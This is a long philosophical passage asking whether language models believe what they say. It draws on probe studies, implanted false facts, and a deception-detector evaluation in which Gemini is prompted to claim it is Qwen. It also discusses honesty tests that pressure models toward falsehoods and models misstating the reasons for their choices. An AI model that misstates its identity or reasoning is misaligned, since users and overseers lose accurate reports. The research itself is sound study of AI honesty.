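According to Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, Juliet believes what she concludes when she thinks carefully. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, calls such views intellectualist because they put belief's connection with speech and conscious judgment ahead of its connection with action. He opposes them but grants that they have some appeal, since beliefs seem to be intelligent states and one might think that only language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to count as intelligent.

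An intellectualist still has to explain Juliet's biased reactions. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, attributes such reactions to aliefs. An alief is a representation, a feeling and a tendency to act that are linked by association, so something in the surroundings can set off all three. For the man on the glass floor, these might be the sight of the drop, fear and an urge to step back. An alief produces behaviour directly, without the desire that a belief needs.

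Schwitzgebel reports Zimmerman's argument about a man who absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to the spot where the bin used to be. It would be out of place to call him ignorant or try to persuade him that someone has moved the bin. These are normal ways to treat someone with a false belief, so Zimmerman concludes that the man doesn't have one.

Schwitzgebel replies that we do treat such people partly as if they had the false belief. We can criticise Ben for stupidly thinking the bridge was still open, and we can remind him of the email. We can praise Juliet for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. If she is in between, we should expect our reactions to be divided, as her dispositions are.

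Other critics doubt that one explanation fits every case. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's examples. *Alief or belief?* defends a contextual view, on which someone with a phobia of heights may deserve a different verdict from someone who hesitates before stepping onto a glass platform. The hesitant person may have some doubt about the glass.

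Intellectualism seems to imply that a language model believes its stated answer. But Gendler favours considered judgments because they respond to evidence, and a model's answers don't always do so. The small logic model answered YES to every problem, whether or not the conclusion was valid, while its internal scores varied with validity. By Gendler's standard, its answers look more like a habit than a belief.

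The answer a model gives after writing out its reasoning is a better counterpart of considered judgment. Researchers could show Y a notice saying that the museum now opens on Mondays. If only Y's answers changed, its bookings would look like a habit that Gendler could ignore. If the bookings changed too, they would also be responding to evidence, and she would have no obvious reason to ignore them.

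### Belief as unguarded conduct

David Hunter takes the opposite view of at least some divided people. He holds that to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would achieve one's goals if p were true. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, although she judges that belief to be false. Hunter calls such beliefs alienated and compares them to the desire of a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. His view suggests that Y believes the museum is open on Mondays, because most of its bookings would serve travellers well if it were open then.

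It would be very odd for Kaipeng to say, "I believe that death is bad, but that belief is false." Hunter could answer that a statement can be odd to make and still be true. Schwitzgebel thinks the oddness points to a deeper problem, which is that someone who rejects p as false is, in at least one important respect, not treating the world as if p were true. He concludes that every alienated belief is an in-between belief. Hunter allows that the in-between verdict may sometimes be appropriate.

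It is harder to tell what counts as unguarded conduct in a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, observe that the best evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone asserted. When a model only converses, its only actions are its words. A model that books tickets provides better evidence, because a booking has consequences that an answer may not.

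Even so, Moore and Botterill's point that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs also applies to bookings. Smith and colleagues add that we can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. If Y books whatever day a traveller mentions first, its Monday bookings are weak evidence of what it believes about the museum.

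### Belief that shifts with context

Rowbottom suggests that an in-between believer's degree of belief is highly sensitive to context. In his barracks, Kaipeng may be concerned only with the philosophical arguments. On the battlefield, where a mistake about death would matter far more to him, he may no longer find those arguments sufficient and may become less confident.

The change need not involve any inconsistency. Let $D(p, B)$ be a person's degree of belief in p given background information $B$. She can have

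$$D(p, B) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad D(p, B_1) = 1$$

at the same time, just as someone can be sure that a shop is closed given that today is Sunday and sure that it is open given that today is Tuesday. If only her mood changes, the shift may be irrational, but people do sometimes form beliefs irrationally. *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* also argues that degrees of belief depend on context, and adds that to believe something outright is to be certain of it in that context.

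The shifting view is easy to apply to language models, because developers and users can change a model's context by writing a different prompt. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message, stating that it was Qwen, another company's model. They had hoped Gemini would lie about its identity, giving them examples for testing lie detectors. But Gemini kept calling itself Qwen. It went back to calling itself Gemini only after fairly extensive questioning, when given convincing evidence that it should ignore the system prompt, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safeguards.

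They compared this with prompts from MASK, an honesty test that pressures models to say false things. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were writing fiction, describing its rigid posture and unwavering gaze. When the researchers wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?", Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK role and identified itself correctly.

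Smith and colleagues think the difference may depend on how plausible a prompt is. They asked four models whether they would be likely to encounter each prompt in real use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK prompts. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

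Gemini may have just been following its system prompt. The researchers reject this explanation because Gemini readily gave up the role when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", and because prompts about fictional characters or political figures didn't have the same effect. They describe some of this evidence as anecdotal, and it doesn't quite rule the explanation out. A model told to pretend can obey an instruction to stop, but an obedient model told it *is* Qwen might go on calling itself Qwen because it has no role to drop. It would help to know whether Gemini also relied on the claim elsewhere, for example by choosing Qwen's manual when a user asked for help with the model's settings.

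### Whether a model needs an overall attitude

As with Geraldine, Schwitzgebel objects that the shifting view doesn't tell us a person's general attitude, such as what Juliet believes about race while she mows the lawn. Rowbottom replies that her degree of belief may stay the same while she mows the lawn, washes the dishes or sleeps, and change only when something specific triggers it, such as meeting a black student. He adds that whenever we say what someone believes, we have a limited range of circumstances in mind, and we don't expect Juliet's beliefs to survive severe brain damage, for example.

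The objection is weaker for a language model than for a person. Juliet keeps her memories when she goes from the lawn to the classroom, but one conversation with a model may have no effect on the next. It seems natural to say that Gemini believes it is Qwen in one conversation and believes it is Gemini in another, without asking what it believes when nobody is using it.

Someone choosing a model for a travel company, however, has to predict how it will behave in future conversations. A supporter of the shifting view could make this possible by listing the contexts in which the model believes p and those in which it believes not-p. The list might look much like the detailed description that Schwitzgebel recommends, but the two views would still differ about a model whose dispositions conflict within a single context.

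Schwitzgebel argues that people can be divided at a single moment too. In his example, Juliet might undervalue a black student's essay on intellectual equality while sincerely judging that its conclusion is true. Rowbottom answers that she may be mistaken about her own degree of belief, or that her belief may be fluctuating quickly. He says that even physicists can only estimate velocity at an instant from measurements over a finite time, and that showing a person has two conflicting attitudes at exactly the same moment would be at least as hard.

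Researchers have less difficulty with a language model because they can save the activations from a single computation and compare a probe's reading of them with the answer that computation produced. A change of context can't explain a conflict between the two. In the Sting example, however, the answer and the probe reading came from separate runs. The model might have represented Sting's job differently in each, so the shifting view could still explain the conflict.

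### Believing both p and not-p

Brie Gertler appears to hold that a divided person believes both p and not-p. Schwitzgebel suggests that she may think a person believes something if they are disposed to affirm it sincerely or if their spontaneous reactions generally fit it. By this standard, Y's answers qualify it as believing that the museum is closed on Mondays, and its bookings qualify it as believing that the museum is open then.

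Schwitzgebel thinks it is merely confusing to say that Juliet believes both things, like calling a computer both reliable and unreliable. If we explain in which respects she thinks and acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, he sees nothing useful in adding that she has both beliefs. On his account, nobody can determinately believe both p and not-p, because nobody can closely match the profiles of both beliefs at once. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid this difficulty by identifying beliefs with stored representations, which can contradict each other.

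Another way to make sense of contradictory beliefs is to say they are of different kinds. Fred Sommers distinguishes taking the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language can, from accepting a proposition as true. Schwitzgebel doubts that divided people's beliefs fall neatly into two such kinds. Without reflecting in either case, Ben might take the correct route if the car in front turned, but drive straight towards the closed bridge if it didn't.

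Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for competing beliefs inside two models, Gemma-3 27B and Llama-3.3 70B, in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?", sometimes after a false claim that it is New York. They use "belief" to mean a representation that arises in response to the prompt, here of Paris or New York, which is a broader sense than most philosophical accounts give it.

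To detect these representations, they took the activations at one token and one layer while the model was reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model. There the activations replaced a placeholder in a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the model then wrote about Paris, this counted as a detection of Paris. They repeated the procedure across tokens and layers and calculated

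$$\mathrm{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b),$$

where $g$ is the model's reasoning, $|g|$ is its length in tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if they detected $b$ in the activations $h_i^\ell$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose they examined 40 sets of activations and detected Paris in 18 of them and New York in 26. Paris would score 0.45 and New York 0.65, a difference of −0.20. A negative difference means that the false answer dominates.

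The median differences for factual questions were as follows.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Merely mentioning New York had a small effect, and claiming that it was the capital had a much larger one. In both models, the false answer was stronger when the claim came from a more reliable source. The model's final answer tended to match the dominant representation.

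Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested whether the representations influenced the answer by strengthening the representation of the losing answer. This moved the gap between the two answers' output scores in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they strengthened, where chance would be 50 per cent. The shift did not necessarily change the model's answer.

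This is good evidence that models represent competing answers and that these representations affect what they say, but much weaker evidence that a model *believes* both answers. A model working out whether to trust a user who says the capital is New York has to represent both cities, just as a detective can think about two suspects without believing each acted alone. The researchers also found that one representation often grew weaker as the other grew stronger, which looks more like choosing between two candidates than having two settled beliefs.

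### A middling degree of belief

Y might simply be unsure, but its behaviour does not fit a single degree of belief, which philosophers often call a credence, as Titelbaum does in *Precise Credences*. The mean of Y's three rates (96 per cent for direct answers, 35 for inferences and 30 for bookings) is about 54 per cent, but a subject with a credence of 0.54 that the museum is closed on Mondays would hedge everywhere. Frank Ramsey, whom Rowbottom quotes, held that someone with a definite degree of belief is willing to bet at the same odds whatever the stake. Y instead answers direct questions as if it were nearly certain that the museum is closed, and usually makes bookings as if it were open.

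Y's rates measure how often it gives an answer, not how confident it is. A subject with a credence of 0.54 in "closed", choosing between "open" and "closed" with nothing else at stake, would say "closed" every time if it always chose the likelier option, and 54 per cent of the time if it chose in proportion to its confidence. Either way, it should rely on "closed" just as often when asked on how many days someone staying from Friday to Monday could visit. Neither policy would produce Y's 96 per cent on direct questions and 35 per cent on questions that require it to reason from p.

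Bookings are less conclusive, because a subject that is unsure whether the museum is closed can still have good reason to risk a Monday visit. Suppose a Monday visit is worth 1 to a traveller if the museum is open and 0 if it is closed, and a visit on another day is worth $v$. If the subject's credence that the museum is closed is 0.54, the expected value of a Monday booking is 0.46, so it should book Monday whenever $v$ is less than 0.46. Another day might be worth that little to a traveller whose other days are nearly full. Y's bookings therefore rule out a middling credence only when combined with its answers to the other questions, where no such risk is worth taking.

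Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a different way to assign a credence to a model, which extends the normalised score for "yes" in the Sting example. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to p, including "yeah" and "indeed", to get $\mathrm{as}(p)$, and those of all the ways of dissenting to get $\mathrm{ds}(p)$. The model's credence is then

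$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{\mathrm{as}(p)}{\mathrm{as}(p)+\mathrm{ds}(p)}.$$

By Hofweber and colleagues' formula, Y's credence in p would be 0.96 if the probabilities behind its answers matched its 96 per cent rate of affirming p and it denied p the rest of the time. The formula is a numerical version of the view that a model believes its stated answer, and Y's bookings don't affect the result. Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

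### No beliefs at all

Hofweber and colleagues also consider an argument that language models don't have beliefs. We can learn a lot from a dictionary, and we can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. So learning from a language model doesn't show that it has knowledge or beliefs.

They grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world. But not every representation is a belief. If someone imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing has gone wrong just because she isn't. If she *believes* that she is the head chef, her belief is defective simply because it is false. The argument then runs as follows:

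1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that it is defective if it is false.
2. Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues.
3. The standard of correctness for its internal states is therefore how much they help with that prediction.
4. A false representation that helps the model predict text is not defective by this standard.
5. So none of the model's internal states is a belief.

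The argument would apply even to a model that had built a detailed picture of the world. If a simpler but inaccurate picture made the model better at predicting text, that picture would serve its purpose.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that this argument has force against models with only this initial training. But developers usually train assistants further, often by rewarding replies that people rate highly. If people reward truthful replies, the model's internal states can also acquire the function of being true. A model could also acquire this function from a camera that connects it to its surroundings, or from training text that developers selected because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough.

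Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that people can only reward what they *think* is true. They point out that philosophers have similar worries about whether perception connects humans to the truth or only to how things appear. They conclude that models with the right further training "might well have beliefs".

The first premise is also open to question. Glüer and Wikforss note that philosophers have interpreted the slogan "belief aims at truth" in various, sometimes incompatible, ways. They favour an account based on the full functional role of belief, including its role in theoretical reasoning. On such an account, whether a model's representation counts as a belief depends on how the model uses it now, not only on what its training rewarded.

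It is also doubtful that a model's training goal sets the standard of correctness for its representations. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and a false belief can sometimes help with that, but few people would conclude that human brains contain no beliefs. Discussing models' goals, Smith and colleagues say that we could describe every animal as aiming to maximise its genetic fitness, but animals don't think about this, and we shouldn't assume that models think about reducing their training errors either. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard because true beliefs often helped our ancestors to survive, a model's representations might have the same standard because true ones often help to predict text.

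Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply equally to Models X, Y and Z, so it would not explain the differences between them. Someone who accepted it could still ask whether Y believes* that the museum is closed, since none of Schwitzgebel's five conditions is about what training rewarded.

### What would favour each verdict

Further tests on Y could give us reason to prefer one of these verdicts to the in-between one:

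- **Y believes its answer.** Its Monday bookings turn out to have a narrow cause, such as a booking form that selects Monday by default. When Y has to choose the day itself, it avoids Mondays, and it also reasons correctly from the museum's being closed.
- **Y believes the opposite.** It says "closed" only in reply to a short, direct question. When it writes an itinerary, explains its plans or corrects a traveller's mistake, it treats the museum as open.
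- **Y shifts.** In any one context its answers, inferences and bookings all agree, and researchers can identify what makes them change together. For instance, Y might treat the museum as closed throughout conversations in English and as open throughout conversations in French.
- **Y believes both.** Researchers find two representations that they can alter separately. Changing one affects Y's answers and the many conclusions it draws from them, while changing the other affects its bookings and a different set of conclusions.
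- **Y is unsure.** Given the chance, it says that it doesn't know or recommends checking the website. A single credence, together with the costs of being wrong, predicts its answers, inferences and bookings.
- **Y believes nothing about the museum.** Its answers and bookings change with trivial differences in wording, and it neither draws conclusions from them nor defends them. To show that Y has no beliefs about anything, researchers would need evidence of a much more general failure, such as Y repeating whatever is most common in its training text even when it has clear evidence that it is false.

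## How divided models are found to be when tested

Models X, Y and Z are invented. To learn which of them real models resemble, researchers would need to find questions where a model's answer conflicts with a probe reading, then examine what else the model does. Most existing studies take only one of these steps. Some compare answers with probe readings on thousands of questions but test nothing else, while others test inference, choice or stability without checking whether a probe conflicts with the answer.

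### How confident the two sides of a conflict are

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions based on internet searches), SciQ (science exam questions), and CREAK (true and false claims about everyday topics). For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with those given by a linear probe on its final layer.

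The probes were always more accurate than the models' answers, but the gap varied widely. GPT-J's answers were right 61.8 per cent of the time on BoolQ, and the probe was right 62.5 per cent of the time. The figures were 84.1 and 88.6 per cent on SciQ, and 50.4 and 71.0 per cent on CREAK.

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three classes. In *confabulation*, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is uncertain. In *deception*, a term they use only to match earlier papers, the model confidently gives a wrong answer and the probe is confidently right. In *heterogeneity*, the answers and the probe are each better on a different part of the data. For instance, the model may confidently give the right answer where the probe is uncertain.

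In most disagreements, either the answer or the probe was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. The Sting example, in which the answer and the probe are both confident, is therefore atypical of these models' conflicts.

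Even the CREAK cases are weak evidence of a hidden belief. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were no better than chance, and a strong bias towards one reply could produce the same pattern, as it did in the small logic model. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template in each experiment, and they think better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration, since the models often assigned far too much confidence to their answers while the probes were well calibrated. The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

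In most of these conflicts, the model is best described as unsure. The few confident contradictions could still be cases of in-between belief, but the study did not test what the models would infer or choose.

### Questions that invite a misconception

More recent models show a much larger gap on questions that tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions. They gave each model correct and incorrect answers to the same question and trained probes to tell the answers apart. The probes reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97.

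Methods that rely on the model's output, such as asking whether an answer is true and recording the probability of "true", were also tested on four of the models and scored only 0.44 to 0.64. The gap between output and probes almost disappeared on ordinary questions. Qwen2-7B's own judgments scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other question sets, including SciQ, while a simple probe scored 0.91 to 0.97.

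Cho and colleagues suggest that the model believes the misconceptions it repeats, rather than repeating them while knowing they are false. If so, the probe might be detecting something that misconceptions have in common, since it learned from hundreds of labelled examples of them.

Their tests on other data give some support to this suspicion. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the ordinary question sets, so they had not found a general marker of truth. Training the probes on several sets at once raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models trained to follow instructions. But these figures come from ordinary questions. It would be more telling to train a probe on ordinary facts alone, then show it the misconceptions and test whether it classifies them as false.

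The models made some use of what the probes detected. When Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations towards "correct" as it wrote its answers, its error rate fell from 56 to 52 per cent. Pushing the other way raised the rate to 61 per cent, while random pushes changed it by less than one point. Most of the wrong answers remained even with the push towards "correct".

These results slightly favour the view that the model believes its answer. Cho and colleagues use the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it also answered that foreign ambassadors to Australia live in Canberra, and directed a traveller there to visit Parliament, its dispositions would be divided. Comparing its answer about the capital with a probe's output cannot show whether it would do these things.

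### False facts that researchers implant

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use a claim when nobody mentions it. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were conceivable, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were absurd to anyone who knows the subject, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

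Researchers compared three ways to implant a fact in a model: stating it in a persuasive system prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with it, and training the model further on 40,000 generated documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model judged which temperature each response fitted better. Prompted and trained models generally used all but the most absurd implanted facts in tasks like these, while edited models often failed to.

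A standard truth probe classified most of the prompted and trained facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, which matched what the models said and did. But as described earlier, models often abandon prompted facts under challenges that don't make them abandon trained facts. So even when a model's answer and a probe agree, the model can be disposed to assert a fact in some situations and abandon it in others.

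The challenges did include some evidence against the facts. One prompt told the model that its training had included something false, and a model that then gave up the fact may only have been responding reasonably. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a method between prompting and training, in which a model learns from documents, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact that the document assumes. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from a prompt alone, but models still gave them up when challenged over several turns.

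In the clearest case of a divided model in Slocum and colleagues' study, a model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks like an in-between belief, but the shifting view can also explain it, if the model believes the false law in one kind of conversation and the true law in the other.

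Another possible explanation is that being asked to find errors makes the model more likely to call something false. The researchers could check this by asking it to find errors in a text that states the true, inverse square law. If it criticised that text too, its criticism would be weak evidence of what it believes. If it criticised only the inverse cube text, then used the inverse cube law again in the next problem, the case for an in-between belief would be much stronger.

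### A conflict in which behaviour sided with the answer

Slocum and colleagues also ran a more demanding probe test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from the true ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods and failed only on the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the end of the model's original training data.

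For many of the facts, the trained model asserts the claim while the probe classifies it as false, which is a probe-answer conflict. The larger model also used facts of the same kind in practical tasks and maintained them when challenged, except the least plausible ones. So the model's other dispositions mostly matched its answers, as they do in Model X. The evidence would be better if both sets of results came from the same model, although Slocum and colleagues report that implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models as in smaller ones.

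They warn that a probe's ability to tell implanted facts from genuine ones does not show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. They found that one of the demanding probes responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up on this. If so, the probe detected how the model had learned the claim, even though the model believed it.

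### Decisions that change while the answer stays the same

Conversely, a model can keep the right answer while its decisions change. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained two very small models on false claims about capital cities, then compared the scores each model gave to the true and false capitals. Each model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

But even in those cases, the model's decisions had often moved towards the false capital. Such cases made up 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one in the smaller model, and 12 of 18 in the larger model. Comparisons between models without the false training gave only about 3 such switches for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

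The smaller of these models is better described as unsure, although it appears to say one thing and act on another. Its preference for the true capital had almost vanished. The gap between the two capitals' log-probabilities, averaged over tokens, had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15, so the true capital went from being about 98 million times as probable as the false one, per token, to about 1.16 times as probable. The researchers would have missed this change if they had recorded only which capital scored higher.

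### Predicting many responses from one degree of belief

If a model is merely unsure, a single degree of belief should predict both what it says and what it chooses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to the far more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

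For every case, they asked for 16 different responses. Three were judgments of probability, and the other 13 were decisions, such as whether to order a kidney test. They assumed that one number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. The chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ was then

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

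The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case, and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder fitted these values on some cases. For a new case, they then estimated $z$ from the model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments.

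Some of the decisions came with instructions about how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. If missing a case of kidney disease is four times as bad as ordering a needless test, the model should order a test whenever the probability of disease is above 1/(4+1), or 20 per cent. If it is only twice as bad, the cut-off is 33.3 per cent. A model with a degree of belief of 30 per cent should therefore order the test under the first instruction but not under the second, so opposite decisions can express the same belief.

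The predictions were good for the most capable models, with a concordance (a generalisation of AUC) between 0.8 and 0.95, and they remained accurate for new subjects and for decisions worded in new ways. One direct question about probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. Weaker models were much harder to predict, and their decisions often depended on whether the same choice was framed as a bet or in terms of costs.

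These results count against the idea that capable models are generally divided between what they say and what they choose. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two underlying numbers instead of one. This should have helped if models commonly had one belief behind their probability judgments and another behind their decisions, but they detected no improvement.

The average could still hide a few divided cases. Behaving like Model Y on 10 of the 500 patients would hardly change a model's overall score. The questions also differ from those that produce the most puzzling conflicts. Nobody is certain who the werewolf is, so a middling degree of belief is usually appropriate, whereas Model Y answers a question of plain fact with great confidence. Smolin and Wilder also used no probes.

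They also found some support for the view that a model's beliefs shift. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability at the end of each conversation. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the reasoning the model had already written. As with Gemini's answers about being Qwen, it may be better to ascribe such a belief to the model in a particular conversation. A probe reading taken before the model reasons and an answer given afterwards may therefore express two different beliefs, held one after the other.

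### The reason a model gives and the one that governs its choice

Models are less consistent about why they choose. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They ran each model with and without extended reasoning and repeated the experiment with policies and software.

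The weight of each attribute was estimated from 400 training problems. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference in levels between the two options. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for adherence (these numbers are invented). If drug A is one level better than the other drug on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on adherence, the contributions are 1.2, 1.8 and −0.8. They add up to 2.2, so the model should choose drug A about 90 per cent of the time. Safety contributes most to this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

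On new problems, the weights predicted the model's choice 80.4 per cent of the time, but the attribute the model named was the one that contributed most to the choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the model named an attribute other than the top one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

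Freedman and Toni then examined 314 mismatches by removing one attribute from the drug descriptions. Removing the attribute identified by their weights changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute the model had named. So the weights better indicated what governed the choice, although the named attribute often mattered too.

The models' dispositions divide here only over claims such as "safety mattered most in this decision", and need not divide over which drug is better. A person can choose the safer drug, sincerely explain that efficacy decided it, and have no doubt about which drug she prefers. She is wrong about her reasons, and the same may be true of the models. Freedman and Toni, who take the idea of superficial belief from Schwitzgebel, claim to have found only a weak form of it, limited to particular decisions.

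### Truth judgments under reframing

A believer should also hold on to a claim when nothing counts against it. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 models and true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The researchers asked whether each statement was true, false or neither. They then asked again after 100 invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and counted how many true statements the model no longer accepted.

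They looked for a similar instability in the models' activations. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. The table shows the share of true statements that each method first accepted and then rejected, calculated from their counts pooled across all the models.

| Subject | Rejected by the retrained probe | Rejected in the model's answers |
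|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2% | 59% |
| Medical uses | 6% | 66% |
| Word definitions | 47% | 53% |

The answers look unstable. The existence of Norminsk is no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, so a model that changes its answer about Surat fails the condition that a belief* be relatively stable without new evidence. For the city statements, a natural interpretation would be that the models' internal representations of the facts stayed stable while their answers changed.

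The two columns measure different things. Retraining the probe shows how far the boundary between "true" and "not true" moves when researchers change the labels. That distance depends on how closely the invented statements resemble the true ones. The model and its activations stay the same, so to learn whether its representation of Surat is stable, researchers would have to record its activations again after it has read the 100 invented statements.

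The answers may also exaggerate the instability. Even without the invented statements, the models accepted only 61 per cent of the true city statements, compared with 94 per cent for the probe. Some were base models, which have not been trained to answer questions, and all had to choose among three lettered options. A long list of statements might disrupt this format whatever its content. The content did have some effect, though. After statements from well-known fiction, such as those about Bikini Bottom, the models rejected 43 per cent of the city statements they had previously accepted, compared with 59 per cent after wholly invented statements.

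When a model abandons a plain fact for no reason, it may have changed its belief or never had a stable one. We could tell which by checking whether its inferences change along with its answer.

### Why "neither true nor false" is not in-between belief

Dies and colleagues used a probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). It has a third outcome, "neither", for statements such as the one about Norminsk, while most truth probes have to classify every statement as true or false. It also uses the activations at all of a statement's tokens, while many probes use only those at the last token. Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal, distinct from those for truth and falsehood.

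"Neither" describes a statement, while "in between" describes a subject's relation to a statement, so finding an internal mark of "neither" is different from finding one of in-between belief. The claim that Surat is in India is true even if a model is divided about it. And a model can have an undivided view that Norminsk does not exist, which it expresses by saying so, declining to plan a trip there and correcting anyone who mentions it.

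A model could also be in between about whether a statement is neither true nor false. For example, it might say that Norminsk is invented and then look up trains to it. Of the seven verdicts, the closest to a "neither" reading is that the model believes neither p nor not-p, since someone who knows that Norminsk is made up will not believe that it is in Jamoates or that it is somewhere else.

The third outcome is still useful for studying conflicts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites in a model's activations, so a low score for "true" does not guarantee that the model represents the statement as false. In the Sting example, a two-outcome probe gave "Sting is a police officer" a score of 0.08. If a three-outcome probe classified the statement as "neither", perhaps because the model did not recognise the name, the probe would not conflict with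 the model's answer.

### The closest existing experiment

*Not One Belief*, by Duc-Vinh Tran, tracks a probe's output and a model's answers through the same conversations. The model first answers a short factual question. The user then asks again, agrees, says the answer is wrong, or suggests another answer. Tran fitted the probe to predict whether first answers were correct and kept it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. Tran also recorded the model's stated confidence, the probability of the words in its answer, and the probability it assigned to its answer being true.

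In Qwen2.5-7B, these four measures moved in different directions. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, while the probability of the answer's words often rose. The probe's score rose both when the model switched to the correct answer and when it stuck to a wrong one, so the score seemed to track whether the model kept an answer more than whether the answer was true. On questions the probe had not seen, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four of the other models.

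Tran argues that measures cannot all estimate one underlying confidence if they respond to different things. Smolin and Wilder found a single degree of belief, which seems to conflict with this, but they found it mainly in much more capable models and studied only what the models wrote.

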